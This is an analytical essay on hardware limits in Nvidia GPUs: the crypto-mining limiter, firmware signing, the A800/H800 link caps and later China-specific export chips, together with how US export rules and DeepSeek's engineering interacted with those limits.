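| 1 | Early RTX 3060 | February 2021 | March 2021, usually one card per computer | May 2022 |
| 2 | Later RTX 3060; RTX 3060 Ti, 3070, 3070 Ti, 3080 and 3080 Ti | May 2021 | August 2021, about 70% | May 2022 |
| 3 | RTX 3050 and 12 GB RTX 3080 | January 2022 | May 2022, 90% | Not reached by the end of May 2022 |

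Nvidia tried again in late May with driver 512.95, which restored the limiter. Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, cites a video of an RTX 3060 mining at 25 MH/s with the new driver, compared with 46 MH/s for a fully unlocked card. Miners could avoid the restored limiter by not installing the driver. Gamers update their drivers often because new releases fix problems with new games, but a mining computer runs one program and can go years without an update.

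Rollback protection would not have helped much, because it depends on owners installing updates, and miners had no reason to install one that would restore the limiter. Nvidia could have built cards that stopped working without a recent driver, but that would have angered gamers who keep an old driver because it is stable. An expiry date on developer drivers would have been a much smaller imposition and would have limited the damage from 470.05.

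Neither measure would have worked against programs such as NBMiner, which changed how they mined rather than the driver. Nvidia could improve its detector only by releasing a new driver or card, while miners would install a faster program the day it came out. A limit on AI chips that depended on recognising certain workloads would have a similar problem.

### Signed firmware on the cards

Because Nvidia's signature checks stopped owners from altering a card's firmware, the main attacks on LHR used either a driver that Nvidia had signed by mistake or modified mining programs.

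Until about 2014, Nvidia cards lacked those checks, and owners could edit the firmware to raise clock speeds or power limits. Peddie explains in *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards* that, with the GeForce 900 series, Nvidia added to its chips a small security processor that prevented a card from starting with unauthorised firmware.

In August 2023 two hobbyists independently released tools that got around some of these protections. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reported that owners could load altered firmware onto cards up to the RTX 20 series. On the RTX 30 and 40 series, the tools bypassed only the check that matches firmware to a manufacturer's model. An owner could load firmware from another version of the card, perhaps one with a higher power limit, but that firmware still had to carry Nvidia's unaltered signature.

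Both tools were slightly modified copies of Nvidia's own program for installing firmware. This suggests that some of the checks ran on the owner's computer instead of on the card, which would make them no stronger than the driver lock on vGPU.

The signature checks lasted almost nine years on the GeForce 900 series and nearly five on the RTX 20 series, far longer than any version of LHR. Demand probably accounts for some of the difference. Altered firmware gave a hobbyist a slightly faster card, while a way past LHR could be worth several dollars a day on every card a mining company owned. Verifying a signature is also easier than detecting what the owner's software is doing, as LHR had to. The 2023 tools came too late to matter for LHR, and they could not load altered firmware onto the RTX 30 cards that had it.

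### Did more cards reach gamers?

Nvidia's stated aim was to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers". The limiter had some effect for a little over fourteen months, from the launch of the RTX 3060 to the NiceHash release, but there is little evidence that it achieved that aim.

Halving a card's mining speed made it less profitable, but miners could still outbid gamers who hoped to pay the list price. In March 2021 Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day, so a miner who wanted to recover the cost within 200 days could pay up to $1,000 for one. At half speed, the profit would be at most $2.50 a day, and the miner could still pay nearly $500, well above the $329 list price. At 70% of full speed, the miner could pay almost $700.

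Miners' accounts fit this arithmetic. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* reports on interviews by PCMag. One miner, Tim Tarshis, had bought nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s because they were easier to find. He ran them at 70 to 74% of full speed. Another, who gave his name as Sev, bought limited cards because resellers had taken the unrestricted ones, and used them to mine a different currency. NiceHash told PCMag that LHR "did not discourage miners at all".

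NiceHash made money from mining and had an obvious interest in saying so. The interviews also covered people who had bought limited cards, so they would have missed anyone the limiter had put off. Sev's account suggests that LHR had some effect, since he turned to limited cards only when the unrestricted ones had gone. If other miners shared his preference, the limiter would have left a few more cards for gamers, though nobody seems to have sales figures to show how many.

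Card prices do not show whether the limiter kept miners away either. They stayed far above list price throughout 2021, when most new GeForce cards had the limiter, but a chip shortage was also pushing them up. They then fell steadily from about the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*. The fall began months before the limiter was fully defeated, and prices did not recover afterwards. If the limiter had been keeping miners away, its defeat should have brought them back.

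By then, mining had become much less attractive for other reasons. Ethereum's price had fallen from a peak of over $4,800 in November 2021 to below $2,000 by late May 2022. Tom's Hardware estimated that an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti made around $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to pay for itself, and Ethereum's developers planned to end mining sooner than that. Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, wrote that higher energy costs had also made mining unprofitable in many regions. He thought it was difficult to judge how much LHR had affected prices.

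Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, when it switched to a system in which people who deposit coins take turns adding to the record. Nvidia reportedly dropped the limiter from its drivers the next month, though reviewers later reported a mining limiter on the RTX 5090 D, a card for China. Miners began selling their RTX 30-series cards in large numbers. TechPowerUp credits these sales and the fall in cryptocurrency prices with making the cards affordable for gamers. Nvidia had hoped CMP cards would prevent another flood of used gaming cards, but enough miners had bought GeForce cards to cause one anyway.

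## The A800 and H800: reduced links between chips

Nvidia's commercial limits protected its own sales, and it could drop them whenever they stopped being profitable. In autumn 2022, it had to build a limit to satisfy US law. New export rules required a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China, and the government did not intend to grant many. Nvidia responded with two export variants, the A800 and the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800 by March 2023, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Companies of that size could assign far more engineers to recovering the lost speed than the hobbyists behind vgpu_unlock could.

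### The October 2022 rule

In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the US Commerce Department had restricted exports of their most advanced data-centre chips. On 7 October the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which writes export rules, issued a general rule, citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The controls on chips took effect on 21 October.

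The rule defined the restricted chips under the classification number 3A090.a, which covered only chips that reached both a computing threshold and a communication threshold. A chip reached the computing threshold if its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. It reached the communication threshold if it could transfer at least 600 GB a second, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" that transfer rate. Many slower chips faced lighter controls, which applied to countries such as Iran and North Korea but not to China.

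Multiplying by the number of bits puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, used the 16-bit example to explain the threshold to exporters in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*. Kendler added that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

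For both figures, the Bureau uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims for the chip in a manual or brochure. Many AI chips have a sparse mode, which skips some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed, but the Bureau counts only the ordinary, dense figure.

A chip's advertised performance could therefore have legal consequences. Biren, a Chinese chip designer, had advertised that its BR100 outperformed rival chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company due to manufacture it, reportedly stopped work while it considered whether the chip exceeded the US threshold, according to Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*.

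### Applying the test to Nvidia's chips

The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. It can also transfer 600 GB a second over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs, so it reached both thresholds. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide to a product Lenovo sold in China, lists the same 312 trillion for the A800 but only 400 GB a second over NVLink. The guide describes this as the only difference between the two chips.

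| Chip | 16-bit operations a second, in trillions | Computing score (threshold 4,800) | NVLink, GB a second (threshold 600) | Under 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800's computing score was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was legal to export because its links were slow enough.

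The A100 was only 4% over the computing threshold. Nvidia could have made a legal version with full-speed links by switching off five of the chip's 108 processors, which would have hurt most customers less than losing a third of the link speed. Reducing link speed worked for both the A100 and the H100, whereas switching off processors would not have worked for the H100, which would have had to lose about 70% of its computing power.

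In *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had stopped at 400 GB a second so that it could sell China a 500 GB version the following year. The rule counts all of a chip's connections, so both chips were closer to the threshold than their 400 GB of NVLink suggests. PCIe, the ordinary expansion slot that links each GPU to the rest of the computer, adds 64 GB a second on the A800 and 128 on the H800, for totals of 464 and 528. An A800 with 500 GB of NVLink would still have been legal, but an H800 with 500 would have reached 628 and needed a licence.

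*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that Nvidia also slowed the H800's double-precision (FP64) arithmetic to comply with regulations. 3A090.a did not require this, since the slower links already took the chip out of that category. Nvidia may have been thinking of the same rule's separate restriction on supercomputers in China. Kendler put the threshold for those at 100,000 TFLOPS of FP64 within a specified volume, a figure that about 1,500 H100s could reach on their tensor cores. The A800 kept the A100's FP64 speed, which was already much lower than the H100's.

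### Counting the links

A chip's total NVLink speed depends on how many links it has. Each link on the A100 and H100 carries 25 GB a second in each direction, which Nvidia counts as 50. The A100 has 12 links and the H100 has 18 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), for totals of 600 and 900 GB a second.

At the same rate, eight links give exactly 400, so the simplest explanation of the cap is that Nvidia left eight links working on each export variant, switching off four on the A800 and ten on the H800. It could instead have slowed all the links, but each chip would then have needed a different odd speed to reach the same total.

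NVLink connects the GPUs inside a server, usually eight of them. Data for another server travels through a network that was already much slower than the capped links, and Nvidia did not slow down the network cards. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) quotes the analyst Wayne Lam, who called the cap a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. It was a downgrade, but it slowed only the traffic between GPUs in the same server.

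### "Cannot be programmed to exceed it"

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, after Reuters found Chinese sellers advertising it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the US government's export control test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

This wording closely follows the rule. If an owner could have restored the missing links with a modified driver, the A800 would have been "programmable to have" 600 GB a second, and Nvidia would have needed a licence to export it even if it shipped at a lower speed. Neither a driver check like the one on vGPU nor a contract term would have been enough to avoid this requirement.

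Signed firmware is less clear. Owners cannot write it, but Nvidia could sign a new version that turned the links back on. The notes to 3A090.a do not define "programmable" or specify who would have to do the programming, so a lawyer could argue either way about a cap that only Nvidia could lift.

Nvidia has not published how it implemented the cap. Its most specific public statement seems to be a spokesperson's comment, reported in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, that the A800's hardware ensures the chip always stays within the rule. That could describe several designs. Fuses might permanently disconnect some of the link circuits on the die. The package around the die, or the board beneath it, might lack the necessary wiring. A fuse might also store only the chip's identity, which signed firmware would use to determine how many links to start.

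HotHardware guessed that Nvidia had used a lock like the Lite Hash Rate (LHR) limiter, but offered no evidence. Unlike LHR, a cap on links applies equally to every program, so changing a program's behaviour cannot get around it. Nellis and Lee report that Nvidia declined even to say how the H800 differed from the H100.

The A800 almost certainly used the A100's die, with circuits for all 12 links still on it. Nvidia said that production began in the third quarter, and its fiscal third quarter ended in October 2022, so production began at most about two months after the restrictions of late August. Designing and manufacturing a new die takes much longer.

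Nvidia also kept the cap where the law did not require it. In November 2023 it began selling a workstation card, the A800 40GB Active, in North America, Europe and elsewhere, but not in China. An Nvidia product marketer told CRN that the card used the same GPU as the A800 server product (*Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*). Nvidia's data sheet lists the card's NVLink speed as 400 GB a second. If lifting the cap had needed only new firmware, Nvidia could have offered these customers the full 600. That it did not is weak evidence that the cap was set by fuses or missing wiring, although Nvidia may have had commercial reasons for keeping it or may not have thought the extra speed worth the effort.

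Nobody seems to have credibly and publicly reported restoring the missing links on an A800 or H800. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the export variants went mostly to large companies' data centres rather than to hobbyists. An engineer who unlocked an H800 there would have had good reason not to announce it, since doing so would have shown the US government that the chip broke the rule's "programmable" condition.

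### What slower links cost

When several GPUs train a model together, each one processes a different part of the data and computes gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. The GPUs must add up their gradients before starting the next step, and NVLink carries the gradients between GPUs within a server.

Suppose eight GPUs each have 10 GB of gradients to combine. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and divides each GPU's gradients into eight slices of 1.25 GB. In each round, every GPU sends one slice to its neighbour, which adds its own values to it. After seven rounds, each GPU holds the finished total for one slice. Another seven rounds copy the finished slices to all eight GPUs. Each GPU therefore sends 14 × 1.25 = 17.5 GB.

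An A100 can send 300 GB a second, half of its two-way total, so the exchange takes 58 ms. An A800 can send 200 GB a second and takes 88 ms. If each step also needs 500 ms of computing, and the GPUs don't compute while exchanging gradients, a step takes 558 ms on A100s and 588 ms on A800s, so the cap makes training about 5% slower.

The same job shows why the H800 lost more. At the H100's speed, the 500 ms of computing would take about 158 ms. The exchange would take 39 ms on H100s and 88 ms on H800s, for totals of 197 and 245 ms, so the cap would make training about 25% slower. When computing is faster, the exchange takes up a larger share of the total time.

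These examples assume that GPUs cannot compute and communicate at once. In practice, training software starts sending some gradients while it is still calculating others. In both examples the exchange takes less time than the computing, so with perfect overlap the cap would add no time. Real programs usually overlap the two only partly, so the cap slows them, but by less than in these examples.

Tensor parallelism is harder to protect from slow links because it splits the calculations within each layer of a model among several GPUs, which have to combine their results before continuing. In a model with 61 layers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 7,168 numbers, each exchange for a batch of 4,096 tokens involves about 59 MB of data. Training typically needs four exchanges per layer. With eight GPUs, the exchanges for one batch would take about 56 ms on H100s and 125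 ms on H800s, and the GPUs would spend much of that time waiting.

Naveen Rao, whose company MosaicML helped customers train models on limited hardware, estimated that the H800 would slow a system by 10 to 30%, according to a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2023). He thought engineers could get around this "algorithmically" and did not expect the cap to be a barrier for perhaps ten years. His business depended on such workarounds, so he may have been optimistic, but his estimate fits the arithmetic.

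An unnamed industry source in the same report considered a worse case, in which training took twice as long and cost $20 million instead of $10 million. The source thought Alibaba or Baidu could easily pay that. Chinese buyers had to compare the H800 with both the H100 and the chips they already owned. Tencent estimated H800s would cut the time to train its largest model from 11 days to four.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, expected the gap between the Chinese and unrestricted products to grow quickly as training requirements increased. A fixed threshold would have widened the gap as the unrestricted chips got faster links. The A800 had two-thirds of the A100's link speed, and the H800 had 44% of the H100's. The B200, Nvidia's next main data-centre chip, has a link speed of 1,800 GB a second, so a version capped at 400 would have kept 22%.

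### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek has given the most detailed public account of training a large model on capped chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training, and Zhao and colleagues later explained how the hardware had shaped the model.

V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 groups of parameters, known as experts, and a small router selects eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. But the experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to move constantly between chips.

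DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Within a server, an H800 could send 200 GB a second over NVLink, of which about 160 was usable. Between servers, each GPU had a network card rated at 50 GB a second, of which about 40 was usable. NVLink was therefore about four times as fast as the network, whereas on H100s it would have been nine times as fast.

If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the GPU would have to send eight copies of the token over the network. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The GPU sends one copy to each of those servers, where NVLink passes it on to the GPUs that hold the experts. This halves the maximum network traffic per token, but the router can't always choose the eight experts that suit the token best.

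This traffic still took about as long as the computing. DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds small batches into the model from both ends of a chain of GPUs. While data from one batch travels between chips, the GPUs compute another. DeepSeek reported that nearly all of the communication between experts could take place during computation this way. The method required the GPUs to store two copies of the model's parameters.

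DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processors on each H800, about 15%, to forward data between the network and NVLink and to combine results. It acknowledged that this "will limit the computational throughput" and asked chipmakers to add separate hardware for the job. It wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia GPUs, so that the code would use less of the chip's cache and interfere less with the other processors, but this did not make the links faster.

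DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data by sending tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one, which halved that part of the traffic. Its engineers tested a more accurate 8-bit format of their own but did not adopt it, because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100% overhead to communication.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek had also saved enough memory in other ways to do without tensor parallelism, according to the technical report. The company still used it when running the finished model, with groups of four GPUs for some of the work.

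### How much of this was due to the cap

Zhao and colleagues call the loss of NVLink bandwidth significant and present several of these choices as responses to the H800's limits. But the network between servers was also a serious bottleneck, and it would have been one for a company with H100s too. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek put eight fast network cards in each server to compensate for the slower NVLink, though Nvidia's own H100 servers also had eight cards of the same speed. Limiting each token to four servers and overlapping communication with computing would probably have helped on H100s as well.

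DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism is easier to connect to the cap, because tensor parallelism relies on fast links within a server. But there appears to be no public comparison of the same training run on H100s and H800s, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much the cap added to the company's training time or expenses.

The number of chips may have mattered more than the speed of the links. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". Filling the network would have made the cluster eight times as large, which would have made far more difference than doubling the link speed.

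### Designing around a limit

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that still had only the eight links' worth of bandwidth they shipped with. Its engineers arranged the work so that the model needed less bandwidth. By the measures of durability, this was not even a partial defeat of the link cap, because it restored none of the missing bandwidth. T-Rex and NBMiner, by contrast, recovered some of the mining speed that Nvidia had withheld.

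The distinction may matter little, however, to a government that wants to slow AI training. The cap was meant to make large models harder to train, and DeepSeek trained one anyway. Anyone proposing bandwidth caps as policy has to consider both how hard the cap is to remove and how much useful work the chip can do with the cap in place.

*FlexLink* (2025) describes a program that comes closer to recovering the lost capability by sending part of the traffic between GPUs over PCIe and the network cards while NVLink carries the rest. Its developers tested it on a server with eight H800s, and the paper's full title claims a 27% increase in bandwidth. In the gradient example, an increase of that size would cut the H800's exchange from 88 ms to 69 ms, compared with 39 ms on an H100. The program does not unlock anything, because it uses connections that Nvidia left at full speed and that the rule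 already included in the chip's permitted total.

These tests are also better evidence of the cap's strength than the lack of press reports. FlexLink appeared in October 2025, almost three years after the A800, and its developers wrote about 4,000 lines of code for a modest improvement at best. DeepSeek's engineers, who could program the chip at a very low level, set aside 15% of its processors to manage communication. If Chinese AI developers had widely known a practical way to restore the H800's links, both teams would have had less reason to work so hard on alternatives. One company could still have a private method.

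Designing around the cap is also harder for some companies than for others. DeepSeek needed specialists in networking, scheduling and low-level programming, whom a smaller company might not have been able to hire. But DeepSeek then published its communication software, DeepEP, for anyone to use. Later users of H800s could start from that code, although they still had to fit their models to the slower links.

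Nvidia could sell the two chips to China for only about a year. In October 2023 the US government issued a new rule that barred both (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*). The A800s and H800s that Nvidia had already delivered stayed in Chinese data centres, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them in 2024. No one has shown that the cap on their links was removed.

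## Export chips after October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security barred the A800 and H800 by dropping link speed from its test and judging chips on computing power. Nvidia then built new reduced-performance products for China, including data-centre chips and gaming cards.

### Why the Bureau dropped link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained in its new rule that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Bureau removed the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products. A year later, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which supported the Bureau's judgement.

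When the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the link test, it also added a second measure, performance density, because a company could otherwise have stayed below the old computing threshold by making smaller chips and selling more of them. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), describes this as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

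### The two measures

The first measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidier version of the 2022 computing score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip could theoretically perform each second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count it as two already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter uses the highest result. As in 2022, only dense speeds count.

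Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992 on an 826 mm² die, has a density of 6.04. Halving the design would give two chips with a TPP of 2,496 each, below 4,800, but each would still have a density of 6.04 and need a licence.

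For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, the seller only has to notify the Bureau, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. This band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

The Bureau treats gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. Above that threshold, the exporter only has to notify the Bureau. Nvidia's 2017 ban on using GeForce cards in data centres helps the company argue that these cards qualify.

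The following figures use Nvidia's published speeds and approximate die areas.

| Chip | Dense operations a second, in trillions | Bit length | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090 D | 588.4 | 8 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
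| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 |

Each of the three Chinese products is less than 2% below a threshold: 2,400 for the H20 and 4,800 for the two gaming cards.

### The H20

The H20, which Nvidia began selling in 2024, has the H100's die design but only about 15% of its AI computing power. It keeps the H100's full NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB a second, which the Bureau no longer counted toward its export limits. It also has more memory than the H100, with 96 GB instead of 80, and a higher memory bandwidth, at 4,000 GB a second instead of 3,350.

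The H20 has faster memory than the H100 but slower arithmetic, which suits it to inference, the work of running a finished model. To generate each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. Reading it once takes 17.5 ms on an H20 and 21 ms on an H100, so with a single user the H20 can produce text slightly faster. Training and reading long prompts depend more on arithmetic. Processing a 4,096-token prompt with the same model requires about 570 trillion operations, which take roughly 1.9 seconds on an H20 and 0.3 seconds on an H100. Verdict (2025) described the H20 as weaker in training but still suitable for inference.

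Nvidia has not explained how it reduced the H20's performance. The chip reportedly has 78 active processors, compared with 132 on the H100. That accounts for only part of the reduction, so each remaining processor must also do AI arithmetic at about a quarter of the normal rate. Fuses could enforce both limits, or signed firmware could enforce the second. If an owner restored the full rate on the 78 processors, the chip's TPP would be about 9,350, almost twice the licence threshold. Nobody seems to have publicly reported doing this, though, as with the H800, that is only weak evidence.

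The density rule also gives Nvidia a reason to leave unused circuits on the chip, because they still count towards the die area. If the H20 had the same computing power on a die smaller than about 740 mm², it would have required a notification, and at 400 mm² or less it would have required a licence. A purpose-built die without the extra circuits would be much harder to unlock, but it would face stricter controls under the rule.

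### The RTX 4090 D

The RTX 4090 was about 10% over the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia could have notified the Bureau and waited, but it announced the RTX 4090 D for China in December 2023. This card has 114 active processors instead of 128 and the same 24 GB of memory.

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D from the same die design as the RTX 4090 but switched off 14 more processors, which is ordinary binning. There seems to be no documented case of an owner turning them back on. However, Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that owners could raise the 4090 D's power limit and overclock it to make up for the lost speed. Owners of the full RTX 4090 could overclock it too, but a card that was legal to export could still match the standard speed of one above the threshold.

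### The RTX 5090 D

Nvidia took a different approach with the RTX 5090 D, released in early 2025. The card has the same number of active processors, clock speeds and 32 GB of memory as the RTX 5090. Only its advertised AI speed is lower, at 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352, a cut of 29%. Both figures include the speed gained from zero-skipping, which the Bureau ignores, so each must be halved before calculating TPP.

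The cut must affect the tensor cores, since the rest of the chip runs at full speed. Tom's Hardware called the method a mystery, and Nvidia does not appear to have explained it since. The limit could be in a fuse, in firmware or in both.

The 2023 TPP definition uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which is assumed to be the highest speed its maker advertises. A chip with a firmware cap could therefore pass based on its advertised speed, though a regulator might argue that its theoretical maximum is higher. The 2022 link test, by contrast, covered chips "programmable to have" a given speed.

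### Reports that the card locked itself

In January 2025, before the RTX 5090 D went on sale, several hardware sites reported that it would slow down when it detected certain uses. They all relied on one user of Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum. According to Tom's Hardware, the user claimed that the card locked its performance after three seconds of AI inference or cryptocurrency mining, could not be overclocked and would not work with a second GPU. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* noted that the card had not yet appeared. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance* translated the post, in which the user was unsure whether part of it also applied to the ordinary RTX 5090.

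Neither Nvidia nor any published test seems to have confirmed the AI lock or the multi-card lock. The Chinese site Expreview later ran language-model benchmarks on the RTX 5090 D and its successor. Khan's summary of the results in *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* mentions no sudden slowdown. A lock that engaged after three seconds would have been hard to miss. Expreview does not seem to have tested two cards together, so the multi-card claim remains open.

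An AI lock that engaged after three seconds would also have done little to satisfy the export rule, because TPP measures peak speed and the card would still have exceeded the limit for the first three seconds. A constant cap on the tensor cores is enough to explain the advertised figure.

Other parts of the post may have been closer to the truth. Reviewers did report a mining limiter on the card, but the claim about overclocking was at least exaggerated. AleksandarK reports in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D Overclocked to a Staggering 3.4 GHz* that the general manager of ASUS China ran one far above its normal speed under liquid nitrogen. He first physically modified the card to let it draw up to 1,000 watts. This is consistent with a fixed power limit, but such modifications are common in record attempts on any card.

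### Limits on bandwidth in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or the two combined, according to Nvidia's securities filing (2025). The government had restored interconnect bandwidth as a control criterion 18 months after dropping it, and added memory bandwidth. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge and that the controls also covered AMD's MI308.

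The government said it was concerned that buyers would use the H20 in supercomputers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, claimed that a Tencent site for training a large model already contained H20s, which very probably broke the rules then in force, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity.

The new limits also blocked exports of the RTX 5090 D to China. Wccftech's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* lists them as 1,400 GB a second for memory, 1,100 for other connections and 1,700 for the total, though these numbers come from press reports, not an official text. The RTX 5090 D's memory delivers 1,792 GB a second, which is above both the reported memory limit and the reported total.

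Nvidia responded in August 2025 with the RTX 5090 D V2. The company disabled four of the card's 16 memory channels, which cut the memory from 32 to 24 GB and the bandwidth to 1,344 GB a second, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI speed stayed at 2,375 trillion operations a second. In Expreview's tests, the V2 was 1 or 2% slower than the first RTX 5090 D in games, up to 10% slower in language-model tests and 19% slower in one 3D-rendering test.

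Nvidia made similar cuts to the RTX 6000D, a professional card for China. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a card with four fewer memory chips than the RTX Pro 6000 and 17% fewer CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its small arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware reports a bandwidth of about 1,398 GB a second, barely under the limit. Removing an eighth of the memory connections alone would have left 1,568 GB a second, so Nvidia probably slowed the memory as well.

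These memory cuts are at least partly physical. An owner who re-enabled the memory channels would still need to add the missing chips to the board. The first RTX 5090 D has all its circuits working apart from whatever slows its tensor cores, so it is the most tempting of these cards to unlock. Nobody seems to have documented unlocking one. This is better evidence of a strong limit than the lack of such reports for the H20, because hobbyists own many 5090 Ds. But buyers could also get an ordinary RTX 5090 through unofficial sellers, which reduced the incentive to try.

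### Beijing's objections

In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the US government would allow H20 sales again (AP News, *Nvidia's CEO says it has approval to sell its H20*, 2025). By the end of that month China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, hidden ways to track or disable a chip remotely. Members of Congress had recently proposed location checks for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches". H20 sales barely recovered, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million from them in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

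In September 2025, Chinese regulators barred the country's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX 6000D, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). Buyers had already shown little interest in the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware reported that a consumer card sold by unofficial sellers cost half as much and ran the same inference tasks faster.

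### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both have a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. The government had moved from allowing reduced chips to allowing a full-performance chip in limited numbers.

The Bureau formally began considering applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to US customers, an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips also passed through the US on their way to China, which let the government collect a 25% tariff. All of these conditions applied before delivery, and none required a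 limit inside the chip.

Few H200 chips reached China at first. In July 2026 a US official described H200 sales as "minimal", according to AsiaOne. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had obtained licences but deliveries remained negligible, and that the US and Chinese governments were still scrutinising the trade.

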